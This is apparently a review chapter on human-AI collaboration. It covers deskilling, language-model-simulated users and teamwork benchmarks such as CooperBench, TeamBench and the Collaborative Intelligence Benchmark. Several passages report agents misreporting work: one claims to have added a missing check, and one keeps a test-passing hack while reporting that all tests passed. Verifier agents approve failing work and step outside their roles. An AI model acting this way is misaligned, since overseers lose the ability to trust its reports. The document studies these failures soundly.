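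A Norwegian trial did not find such a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
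|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), but this interval overlaps with the Norwegian one, and the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

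The Norwegian trial also had no control group, and the less experienced doctors gained practice during it, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it much. Skill loss therefore remains a plausible risk for experts, but there is no strong evidence of how large or common it is.

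*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. The loss matters where the AI is weak or absent. Checking an agent's work is one such case, because the person needs the skill when the agent has made a mistake.

### Scoring the team and the person separately

A company that measures only its teams' results would not notice a decline in skill until it had to work without the agent. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, therefore propose separate scores for joint performance, dependence and unaided ability:

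joint gain = (team's score − better member's score) ÷ better member's score

dependency ratio = agent's score alone ÷ team's score

skill drift = change in the person's unaided score ÷ time between tests

The joint gain is −0.05 for the hotel reviews and +0.11 for the birds. The dependency ratio is less useful because it depends only on the agent's and the team's scores, so it can't show who did the work or whether the person could manage without the agent. For the birds it is 73 ÷ 90 = 0.81, which Di Santi and Florida would label as dominated by AI, even though people identified birds better than the AI did.

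Regular tests with the AI switched off can help answer that last question by measuring skill drift. If the manager's unaided score on 100 quotes fell from 70 to 66 over six months, her drift would be about −0.67 points a month. But the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so a fall of 4 could easily be chance. Testing thirty managers would reduce the standard error of their average change to about 1.2 points if they all changed by similar amounts. The company would also need to test some managers who had never used Penny, as in Wang and Baiocchi's trial design, because the later quotes might be harder.

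Di Santi and Florida have tried their scores only in a computer simulation. No version of their basic model produced a joint gain, even when people's skills did not decline. A gain appeared only after they added a term that let human skill contribute directly to the team's result. This result illustrates their view that keeping people skilled is not enough if the way of working gives them nothing useful to do. However, it follows from how they built the model and is not evidence about real teams.

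They also recommend improving joint performance only if unaided ability does not fall. This rule would be too strict if applied to every skill, since few companies would give up spreadsheets to protect mental arithmetic. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to test the skills that people need when the machine fails. Penny's manager may not need to build a forty-line budget by hand, but she does need to be able to tell from a supplier's quote whether the price includes tax.

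## Simulated people in simulated workspaces

To learn how people and agents should divide their work, researchers would ideally have the same team do the same task under every arrangement. This is nearly impossible with real people, who remember the task, improve with practice and get tired. Long tasks with several people per team are also expensive. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate the people. A simulated person is cheap, has no memory of earlier sessions and gets the same instructions each time, so researchers can change one condition and keep everything else the same. Because a language model's output is partly random, researchers usually run each condition several times.

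In a simulated version of the budget review, one model would run Penny and another would play the manager. The manager would have instructions that Penny can't see, such as a rule that all prices must include tax. At each step, a program gives the next participant the task, the current state of the shared folder, the messages so far and the earlier actions. The participant replies with one action, such as opening a quote, changing a line or sending a message. The program carries out the action and returns the result, which researchers call an observation. It also logs who did what and what they saw, so researchers can score the finished budget and then find the step where an error got through.

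### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a software environment for such sessions, with either simulated or real people. The workspace has shared parts, such as a text editor, and private parts, such as a search window. The program notifies everyone when a shared part changes, but only the recipients when someone sends a message. Nobody has to wait for a turn, so a person can send three messages in a row or edit the text while the agent is still working on it.

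GPT-4o simulates the person. It has hidden information about the task, such as the budget for a trip, and chooses among five kinds of action: answering a question, giving feedback, working on the task directly, doing nothing and ending the session. The three tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a scientific paper and analysing tables of data.

Agents that could talk to a simulated person usually produced better results than the same models working alone, but they more often failed to finish within the 30-step limit. With GPT-4o as the agent and the best design for collaborating, finished travel plans scored 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o alone. However, only 74% of the teams finished, compared with 87% of the agents working alone. If unfinished plans count as zero, the team scored 0.49 and the agent alone 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the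 team scored higher on both measures (0.64 against 0.57 when unfinished plans count as zero).

Shao and colleagues then had 99 real people work with the GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. People preferred the joint result to an agent's solo result in 86% of travel sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of related-work sessions. They may have favoured the joint result because they had helped to make it. Unlike the simulated people, they finished every task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to people making sure the work got done.

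The agent failed in similar ways with real and simulated people. Communication failures, such as not reporting progress, occurred in 65% of real sessions and 80% of simulated ones. Across 26 kinds of failure, those common with real people also tended to be common with simulated people (rank correlation of 0.80). Simulated people therefore seem useful for finding an agent's faults. The similarity is weaker evidence that simulated people act like real ones, because the categories describe what the agent did wrong.

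Shao and colleagues also showed annotators pairs of sessions, one with a real person and one with a simulated person. The annotators called the two indistinguishable in 26% of their judgements. When they picked one as simulated, they were right 56.9% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. They made only about 110 such picks, so their true accuracy could have been as high as two-thirds. A single session can also look plausible even if simulated people as a group behave differently from real ones.

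### When more collaborators make a team worse

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) used Collaborative Gym to study what happens when more people join an agent. The 38 tasks were archaeology problems from DiscoveryBench, a collection of data-analysis problems with reference answers. The agent worked alone, with one simulated collaborator or with two. One collaborator played a data analyst, who chooses variables and checks numbers. The other played a researcher, who checks whether the answer fits the question and the evidence supports it. DeepSeek V3.2 played every participant.

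Each team with collaborators worked under four arrangements. In the basic one, they only shared the workspace. In the second, they first wrote a shared memory, which recorded who knew what, who was responsible for what, the work plan and the evidence the final answer needed. In the third, certain actions took effect only after a participant chosen by the researchers approved them. The fourth combined the shared memory with approval steps, and the team decided which actions needed approval and from whom. Including one in which the agent worked alone, there were 13 variants. Running each variant three times on each of 38 tasks gave 1,482 sessions.

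The agent alone scored 0.71 out of 1. The teams' average scores were as follows.

| Agent's collaborators | Basic | Shared memory | Approval steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both collaborators | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

In the basic arrangement, the largest team did worst. Kotalwar and colleagues interpret this as process loss, in which poor coordination makes a team achieve less than its members could. A team that left everything to the agent would have scored about 0.71, so on these averages the three participants lost at least 0.08 by working together. Shared memory and approval steps together raised the three participants' score by 0.13.

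These differences are uncertain because each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. If the scores were independent, the drop from 0.71 to 0.63 would be about one standard error of the difference, the gain of 0.13 would be about 1.7, and the best team's lead over the agent alone would be 0.7. All the teams did the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only the separate averages. The results suggest that structure helps a three-member team, but not that such a team is better than the agent alone.

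The logs include an example of a useful warning going unheeded. The task asked in which century copper had its first peak. In a basic session, the simulated data analyst asked for broader evidence and a check that the answer fitted the question, but nothing required the agent to act on these requests. The agent smoothed the data and reported a peak in the 9th century BCE, whereas the reference answer was the 35th. In a session with both kinds of structure, the analyst's check came before the final answer and led to a new calculation. Kotalwar and colleagues chose these sessions as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happened.

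To measure how evenly participants shared the lead, Kotalwar and colleagues used a score from Collaborative Gym called initiative entropy. A language model marks each message that directs the work or establishes a shared understanding. If p is a participant's share of these messages,

normalised initiative entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all participants) ÷ log(number of participants)

Suppose that Penny, the manager and a finance officer account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the initiative. With natural logarithms, the score is

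(0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230) ÷ 1.099 = 0.73

The score is 1 when participants split the initiative equally and 0 when one participant takes all of it. If two of three participants split the initiative equally and the third takes none, this formula gives 0.63. Shao and colleagues' original version gives 0 whenever any participant takes no initiative.

Among the three-member teams, initiative entropy rose from 0.54 in the basic arrangement to 0.85 with both kinds of structure. But sharing the lead more evenly isn't enough to improve the work. When the agent's only collaborator was the researcher, adding shared memory raised the entropy from 0.37 to 0.69, while performance fell from 0.68 to 0.64. With the added structure, three-member teams also sent an average of 18 messages per session instead of 6, though they took about the same number of other actions. Unlike simulated people, real colleagues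 would lose time reading and answering the extra messages.

Simulated people may also need this structure more than real people do. In Collaborative Gym's data-analysis task, the GPT-4o agent's sessions had an average entropy of 0.40 with simulated people and 0.74 with real ones. For two participants, these scores correspond to splits of about 92/8 and 79/21. Shao and colleagues recruited people with relevant expertise or a practical need, which may explain part of the difference. But if simulated people are unusually passive in this kind of task, some of the gain from structure may come from correcting a problem that is milder in real teams.

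One model played everyone, so the two collaborators had different instructions but the same underlying knowledge. Real specialists would know things that the agent did not, so a team could gain more from them and lose more by ignoring them. The simulated collaborators could see the agent's messages and the shared workspace, but not the full history of the agent's actions.

A simulation like this can show whether an arrangement lets a warning get lost before the work is finished, and whether a new rule prevents that, but only for members who behave as these models do. It can't show whether a real approver would read what she approves. Kotalwar and colleagues recommend using such simulations to find promising arrangements before testing them on people.

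### Setting the strength of a bias

Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) found in *CoBRA* that describing a person in a model's instructions is an unreliable way to control the simulated person's biases. Telling a model to play a manager who defers too readily, for example, may not produce one. They expected a simulated economics professor to be less sensitive than a simulated shopkeeper to whether a choice was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In only one of the four models they tested was this the case.

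CoBRA instead measures a simulated person's bias, adjusts the model and measures again until the bias reaches the level the researcher wants. It covers four biases and tests each with text versions of two well-known experiments.

| Bias | Experiments | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Authority effect | Milgram's obedience study | Rates a claim made by an expert or institution |
| | Stanford prison experiment | Decides how strictly to treat people under its command |
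| Bandwagon effect | Asch's line study | Rates a claim that everyone else in the room accepts |
| | Hotel towel study | Decides whether to reuse towels when 75% of guests do |
| Confirmation bias | Wason's card task | Chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule |
| | Biased information study | Chooses among articles for and against a claim |
| Framing effect | Asian disease problem | Compares lives saved with lives lost |
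| | Insurance study | Compares being protected with avoiding a risk |

Each question has five possible answers, worth from 4 points for the most biased to 0 for the least. The bias index is the average number of points, weighted by how likely the model is to give each answer. In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities of the five answers, starting with the most biased, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The index for that question is

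(4 × 0.4) + (3 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.05) + (0 × 0.05) = 2.95

A second wording of the question gives 3.00, so the average is 2.975. The version of Milgram's study averages over 75 wordings.

CoBRA can adjust the model in three ways. The simplest is a prompt that tells it to act with, say, 60% authority bias, where 0% means never trusting authority figures and 100% means always trusting them. The second changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. The researchers compare the activations when the model has instructions to be biased, to be unbiased and neither, which gives them a direction, v, that corresponds to the bias. They then move each activation h along it:

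new h = h + strength × v

The third way is to train one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased answers, then add a multiple of the difference between their weights to the original model's weights. The second and third ways need access to the model's internals, so only prompting works for most commercial models.

Liu, Shang and Jin report how well these controls adjust the level of bias, but not how far a simulated person typically ends up from a requested value such as 2.6. Raising the setting nearly always increased the bias. The average rank correlation between setting and bias ranged from 0.86 for prompts to 0.94 for the best way of changing activations, where 1 would mean perfect order. Correlations were weakest on Wason's card task, at 0.43 to 0.75. Prompts covered the widest range, about 2.6 of the 4 points compared with about 2 for the other methods, but produced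 the most uneven steps. Settings chosen on the insurance questions also put simulated people in nearly the same order on the disease questions.

Some of the text versions measure something different from the original experiments. Milgram observed whether people would give what they believed were painful electric shocks, while in CoBRA the simulated person judges how convincing a professor's claim is. The original disease problem compared how often people took a gamble when the options were described as lives saved and as lives lost. In CoBRA's example, the simulated person sees both descriptions side by side and chooses between them. A high index therefore shows a tendency to give certain answers to these questions, and that tendency may not match the human bias with the same name.

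A researcher could use CoBRA to simulate managers with low, medium and high authority bias and see whether an approval step catches planted errors at each level. This would show how much the approval step depends on a careful approver, but not how biased real managers are, because the researcher chose the levels. None of CoBRA's four biases is automation bias, and the authorities in its version of Milgram's study are experts and institutions rather than AI agents. Liu, Shang and Jin write that such simulations can suggest hypotheses about people but are not evidence about how human minds work.

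### Do simulated people behave like people?

The most direct way to test simulated participants is to repeat published experiments with them. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 classic studies of judgement, economic games and social behaviour, using ten models. When people had shown an effect, the simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite one in 50% of comparisons. For example, people's choice between a safe option and a gamble depended on whether the wording stressed gains or losses, but simulated participants often chose the safe option with either wording. When the simulated effect was in the right direction, it was less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect in 54% of cases.

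The researchers also scored how closely the sizes of the effects matched. A score of 1 means an exact match, and a score near 0 means no correspondence. If three human effects were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a simulation doubled all of them, it would score about 0.44. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.292. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the same project, calculated scores somewhat differently and reported a best score of 0.265. It estimated that a perfect repetition of the studies with people would score about 0.93, so chance variation in the original studies can't explain the low scores.

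More detailed descriptions of the participants helped only a little. Agreement about whether an effect occurred rose by 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the descriptions added characteristics such as age and occupation. Adding a life story made no difference on average. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models might do better, but the technical report found that larger models did not reliably match people more closely than smaller ones.

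Simulated people also differ from real ones when they work with an agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests. The simulated customers behaved more alike, gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks from the same benchmark varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulations underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, compared with results from people in four countries.

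*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reports the closest test of reliance on an AI. Wang and Hu repeated the Rel-A.I. experiment, in which 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI sounded certain, fairly confident or unsure. The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on the AI, averaged over the subjects.

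| The AI's answer began with words like | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain it's" | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| "I think it's" | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
| "I'm not sure it's" | 9% | 11% | 0% | 77% |

All three models relied on the AI more when it sounded certain than when it sounded unsure, but the difference was much smaller than it was for people. Mistral Small came closest to the human results of the four models that Wang and Hu tested by calculating the probability of each choice. Its average error was still 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for guessing the overall human average every time. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with 50 other people would give an average error of about 2.5 points. Giving Phi 3.5 a variety of personalities cut its error from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but made it worse at reproducing the differences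 between subjects.

The comparison uses only one human study and includes no leading commercial models. It also doesn't measure over-reliance, because participants never saw whether the answer was right. Nobody appears to have shown that simulated people reproduce automation bias toward an AI partner. Penny's company therefore can't use a simulation to find out how much its managers trust Penny or how many wrong lines they would approve. Depending on the model, simulated managers could look far more suspicious or far more credulous than the real ones, so the company couldn't correct the result by a fixed amount.

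A better test would use an experiment on automation bias that already has human results. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants accepted more wrong emissions figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A simulation would have to reproduce both the share of errors accepted and the increase caused by the extra work. The increase may be harder to reproduce, because typing a correction doesn't take effort for a language model as it does for a person.

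## Benchmarks of how well an agent works as a teammate

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks test a model working alone. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks of teamwork, in which a model works with other agents, simulated people or, in a few cases, real people. A company choosing a model to run Penny could consult these benchmarks, but it would need to know what the scores measure.

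"Collaboration quality" has no agreed definition. Depending on the benchmark, a high score can mean that the team did good work, that it worked efficiently or that the agent's partner felt well treated. The meaning of "social coherence" is even less settled, and no established benchmark appears to have a score by that name. The phrase can describe how consistently an agent maintains common ground with its partners, keeps its commitments, sticks to its role and repairs misunderstandings. Researchers have tested each of these behaviors separately.

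Two recent measures come close to the broader idea. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) rates the coherence of a coding agent's conversations with a user from 1 to 3. A conversation scores 3 if each message follows from the previous ones and the whole leads toward solving the user's problem, 2 if only one of these is true, and 1 if neither is. The rating covers only the conversation, so an agent that promised a change and never made it could still score well.

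In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define "collaborative competence" as the ability to establish common ground, maintain a shared understanding of the task, balance individual and collective interests, and repair misalignment. After every action in a simulation, they ask the agents how they see the task and their partners' intentions. In the standard version of a trading game, agents built on Llama-4 scored 0.88 for grounding, compared with 0.79 for those built on Claude 4.6 Sonnet. But the Llama-4 agents accepted none of each other's trade offers and earned an average of 173, while the Claude agents earned 285. Agents can therefore give answers that suggest a shared understanding without being able to act on it together.

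### Common ground and repair

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the most direct test of common ground with real people. It adapts a puzzle from earlier research on pairs of people. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four tiles. The other, the Worker, has 24 tiles, many similar, and tries to reproduce the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. In half the sessions, the Helper also receives a picture of the Worker's progress. Each pair does four puzzles with the same four tiles in new arrangements, so the partners can save effort by settling on short names such as "the spiral". A puzzle counts as solved only if the final pattern matches the target exactly.

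Forty people each worked on puzzles with GPT-4.1, half as Helpers and half as Workers. These human-AI pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, as pairs of people had in earlier studies, but they did not become more accurate over the four puzzles. When the Helper can't see the Worker's progress, pairs of people usually talk more to compensate. The human-AI pairs used about as many words as when the Helper could see it, and made fewer clarifications and corrections.

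In one session without the picture, a Worker placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see her progress and went on to the next instruction instead of asking her to describe what she had placed. In another session, a person corrected GPT-4.1 by telling it to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when the same tile came up in the next puzzle.

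People adapted to the agent more than it adapted to them. GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" even once a shorter name would have been enough. It also mentioned its software's ID numbers for the tiles, and some people began using them. If Penny's manager started writing supplier codes instead of names because Penny handles codes better, an observer might mistake their shared vocabulary for common ground, even though only the manager had adapted.

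Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old. They also compared their results with earlier studies instead of having pairs of people work on the same puzzles. Some of those studies used spoken conversation, so some of the differences from human pairs may come from typing.

### Kept commitments

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two coding agents can work together on the same software. Each of the 652 tasks gives the agents different features to add. The agents work in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time, but can't see each other's changes. A program then merges the changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the changes merge and all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

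In the January 2026 version, pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing the same work. On 46 selected tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Their messages helped them avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

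Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts by hand. They attributed 42% to agents that ignored what a partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to broken commitments, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one example of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't see the agent's copy of the code, so it had to trust the report.

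Splitting a job has drawbacks for any two workers, so the gap between pairs and single agents does not by itself show that agents are bad partners. In a later version, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. The failures are therefore unlikely to be due to the tasks or a lack of coding skill. These results are weaker evidence about a shared workspace like Penny's, where a partner can open the file and look.

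### Keeping to a role

When a manager asks one agent to write a budget and another to check it, the second agent should only check it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each task among three roles. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the files. The Executor edits the files but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's results and decides whether to approve them. The operating system enforces these limits, and a program grades the finished work. The benchmark has 931 tasks, mostly in software and data analysis.

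When the roles were only written instructions, Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times when the system enforced the roles. The teams' pass rates hardly differed (43% and 41%), so scoring only the finished work would have missed this difference. However, Executors took over planning more often when roles were enforced, and agents overall stepped outside their roles in about 6% of turns in both cases.

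The Verifiers were poor at catching failed work. When they gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic grading, they approved it 49% of the time, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. They wrongly rejected passing work less than 19% of the time. In many runs the Verifier gave no verdict, and counting these as non-approvals lowers the rate of wrong approvals to 22%. All three models in this part of the study were small, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models.

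Some Verifiers approved work without opening the evidence. Others didn't check the work against the requirements and just repeated the Executor's statement that it was finished. A person who signs after reading only Penny's summary makes the same mistake.

It is unclear whether having a Verifier helped these teams. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, removing it raised the average share of checks passed by 5.5 percentage points. But *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalysed runs of six models on 28 tasks, found that removing the Verifier lowered the share of tasks that passed completely by 11 to 12 points. The two analyses used different models, tasks and scores.

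A small scoring rule can also create an apparent benefit of teamwork. Under the default grading, full teams passed 35.4% of these 28 tasks and single agents with all the information passed 15.9%. But single agents often didn't write the required sign-off file. When the reanalysis ignored failures due only to the sign-off, as TeamBench's leaderboard does, the rates became 36.0% and 31.1%. The team's lead shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer significant.

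Kim and colleagues also had people do TeamBench tasks, in 40 sessions with 18 participants. In the sessions with agents, the person acted as Verifier, and agents planned and did the work.

| Who did the task | Sessions | Median time | Median actions | Sessions approved | Sessions that passed every check | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 12 | 11 minutes | 6 | Not recorded | 1 | 80% |
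| One person with two agents | 17 | 3 minutes | 2 | 16 | 4 | 79% |
| Three people | 11 | 26 minutes | 39 | 11 | 0 | 60% |

People working with agents therefore approved at least 12 of the 13 pieces of work that failed a check. They spent a median of three minutes and took a median of two actions, so many can't have examined the work closely. But the three-person teams put in much more effort and still approved all 11 of their failing pieces, so approving bad work is not unique to people who work with agents.

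The sessions are weak evidence about how often people over-rely. People chose their own arrangement, the arrangements had few tasks in common, and the three-person teams mostly did hard tasks. Kim and colleagues graded the work afterwards and could not fully reproduce one of the software tests, so some work graded as failing may have been fine. Some participants may also have relied on the agents because they wanted to finish the study, rather than because they trusted them. The researchers' analysis plan would exclude sessions with agents that lasted less than five minutes from comparisons of results, and at least nine of the 17 sessions with agents were that short.

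### Efficiency and a considerate manner

The benchmarks above score what a team produces. *CollabBench* (2026) also scores how an agent treats its partner. In one game, two players search a house for objects and bring them to a particular place. In the other, they cook dishes against the clock. The model under test plays with a person whom DeepSeek-V3.1 simulates from a profile of personality traits and matching habits, such as hesitating or sending many messages.

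The efficiency scores measure the steps needed to finish the household task or the points earned in the kitchen, how much the results vary between partners, and how much text the agent generates. For the affective scores, DeepSeek-V3.1 rates the agent on three qualities. Helpfulness means that its messages are clear and useful. Trustfulness, in this benchmark, means that it reliably understands and carries out the partner's instructions. Empathy means that it notices the partner's state and responds supportively. In one example, a brisk agent tells its partner Bob which room to search, while a more considerate one first says it understands his anxiety.

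The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to be a better partner. They rewarded it for finishing the task, sending messages and earning high ratings from a language-model judge on qualities such as helpfulness and empathy. The table gives results for the household game, averaged over the two player positions.

| Model | Steps to finish | Helpfulness | Trustfulness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
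| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 87.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 67.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Training made the small model much faster and raised its empathy score to GPT-5.2's level, but its helpfulness score was still about half of GPT-5.2's. An average of the three ratings would partly hide this gap. Learning to express sympathy is also easier than learning what a partner needs to know. In addition, the training rewarded the model for scoring well with a judge much like the one that later tested it.

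The gains also appeared outside the judge's ratings, when fifteen people played the household game with three versions of the small model. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the fully trained version clearly higher than the version trained only for efficiency, which they described as efficient but cold. The group was small and young, and only one question concerned empathy.

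Efficiency scores can also be high when teamwork is poor. In simulations, models trained only for efficiency finished faster but gradually stopped communicating and played as if they were alone. A company that rewarded Penny only for finishing budgets quickly might get a similar result.

### Separating teamwork from ability

A small model may be a poor partner simply because it is bad at the task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) separates teamwork from ability by scoring a model only on tasks it can solve alone. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, published in November 2026, has 240 tasks that draw on accident reports, clinical cases, coding tests and negotiations.

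Every task comes in three versions. In the first, the model works alone and has all the facts. In the second, it works in a team of two to five and nothing goes wrong. In the third, which is the actual test, a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. This teammate's lines are fixed, and language-model judges choose the next one by labelling the model's last message, for example as complying or objecting. Other language models play the remaining teammates. A program checks the final result, such as the team's answer or the state of its files.

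The model's score on each of eight dimensions is

dimension score = points earned in test runs ÷ number of test runs (counting only tasks the model solved alone)

Suppose a model working alone solves 24 of the 30 tasks on taking initiative. Only those 24 count toward its score, and each test runs three times, which makes 72 runs. If the model passes 54 of them, it scores 75% on that dimension. The overall score is the average of the eight dimension scores.

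The table shows Wu and colleagues' results for five leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Dimension | What goes wrong in the test | Average score | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96 | 93 to 98 |
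| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't realise that a fact matters | 88 | 74 to 94 |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem | 83 | 67 to 94 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has left behind cheating or a false record | 81 | 64 to 98 |
| Taking initiative | Something needs doing and nobody is responsible for it | 73 | 54 to 87 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 | 37 to 56 |
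| Handling conflict | A teammate demands its own split and threatens to leave | 16 | 8 to 30 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score of the 19 models, 76.6 out of 100, which rose to 82.2 with more reasoning effort. The seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 41.6. General capability predicts much of a model's overall score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by as much as 11 points. Separate runs gave very similar scores (correlations of at least 0.98), so random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

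In one initiative task, which resembles Penny's work, the model places orders for a university, and a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an approved order for £18,640 planned for Monday. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. In a hospital scheduling task, Opus found a colleague's dangerous mistake, while Astra never opened the list. Both models could do both tasks when working alone.

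Wu and colleagues also examined whether models failed because they missed a problem or because they noticed it and didn't resolve it. In the initiative tasks, models had noticed the need in only 12% of their failures. In the takeover tasks, most failures came after the model had recognised that something was wrong. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 inherited code with a line that existed only to pass a faulty test. It called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. A company would need different remedies for these two kinds of failure.

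Counting only the tasks a model solved alone removes only some of the effect of ability. The solo version runs once, so a weak model may qualify for a task through luck. A team task also spreads information over several rounds of messages, so a model that loses track of long conversations will do badly even if it is a considerate partner. The team version without problems helps separate this weakness from poor teamwork, since every model passed most of those tasks and scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate caused trouble.

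Each model also gets its own set of tasks, which could favour a model that solves only easy ones. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models in pairs on tasks that both had solved alone. The higher-ranked model won 294 of 300 comparisons.

The conflict score is harder to defend. In one task, two groups divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and the model should find the split with the highest combined value. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to walk away. Accepting the lower split counts as giving in and scores zero, while holding firm without reaching an optimal agreement scores half a point. Many managers would prefer a colleague who gives up two points to settle a dispute. The highest conflict score, 53, went to Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 6 on emotional intelligence and 0 on initiative. Wu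 and colleagues acknowledge that their rule rewards firmness, and report that the leading models' deals under pressure reached 95% of the best possible joint value.

### Whether language-model judges agree with people

Judges matter less when a program checks the result, as in CooperBench and TeamBench. In the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, judges label messages but don't grade the final work. Two people each labelled 20 messages without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed with the judges on 33 of the 40 (95% confidence interval 70% to 92.5%). Five of the seven disagreements didn't affect the result. In the other two, the judges' label led the scripted teammate to give way, and the model then passed. Agreement was lowest for sharing and seeking information, at four of seven messages, but seven messages are too few to show how reliable the judges are on that dimension.

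Judges appear to have more trouble rating coherence than style. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* compared a judge's ratings with people's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for how natural an agent sounded and 0.51 for whether its conversation was coherent. When people rated one system significantly above another, the judge ranked the two in the same order in 100% of comparisons for naturalness and 84% for coherence. A benchmark that relies on such a judge will therefore measure how pleasant a conversation is more accurately than how useful it is.

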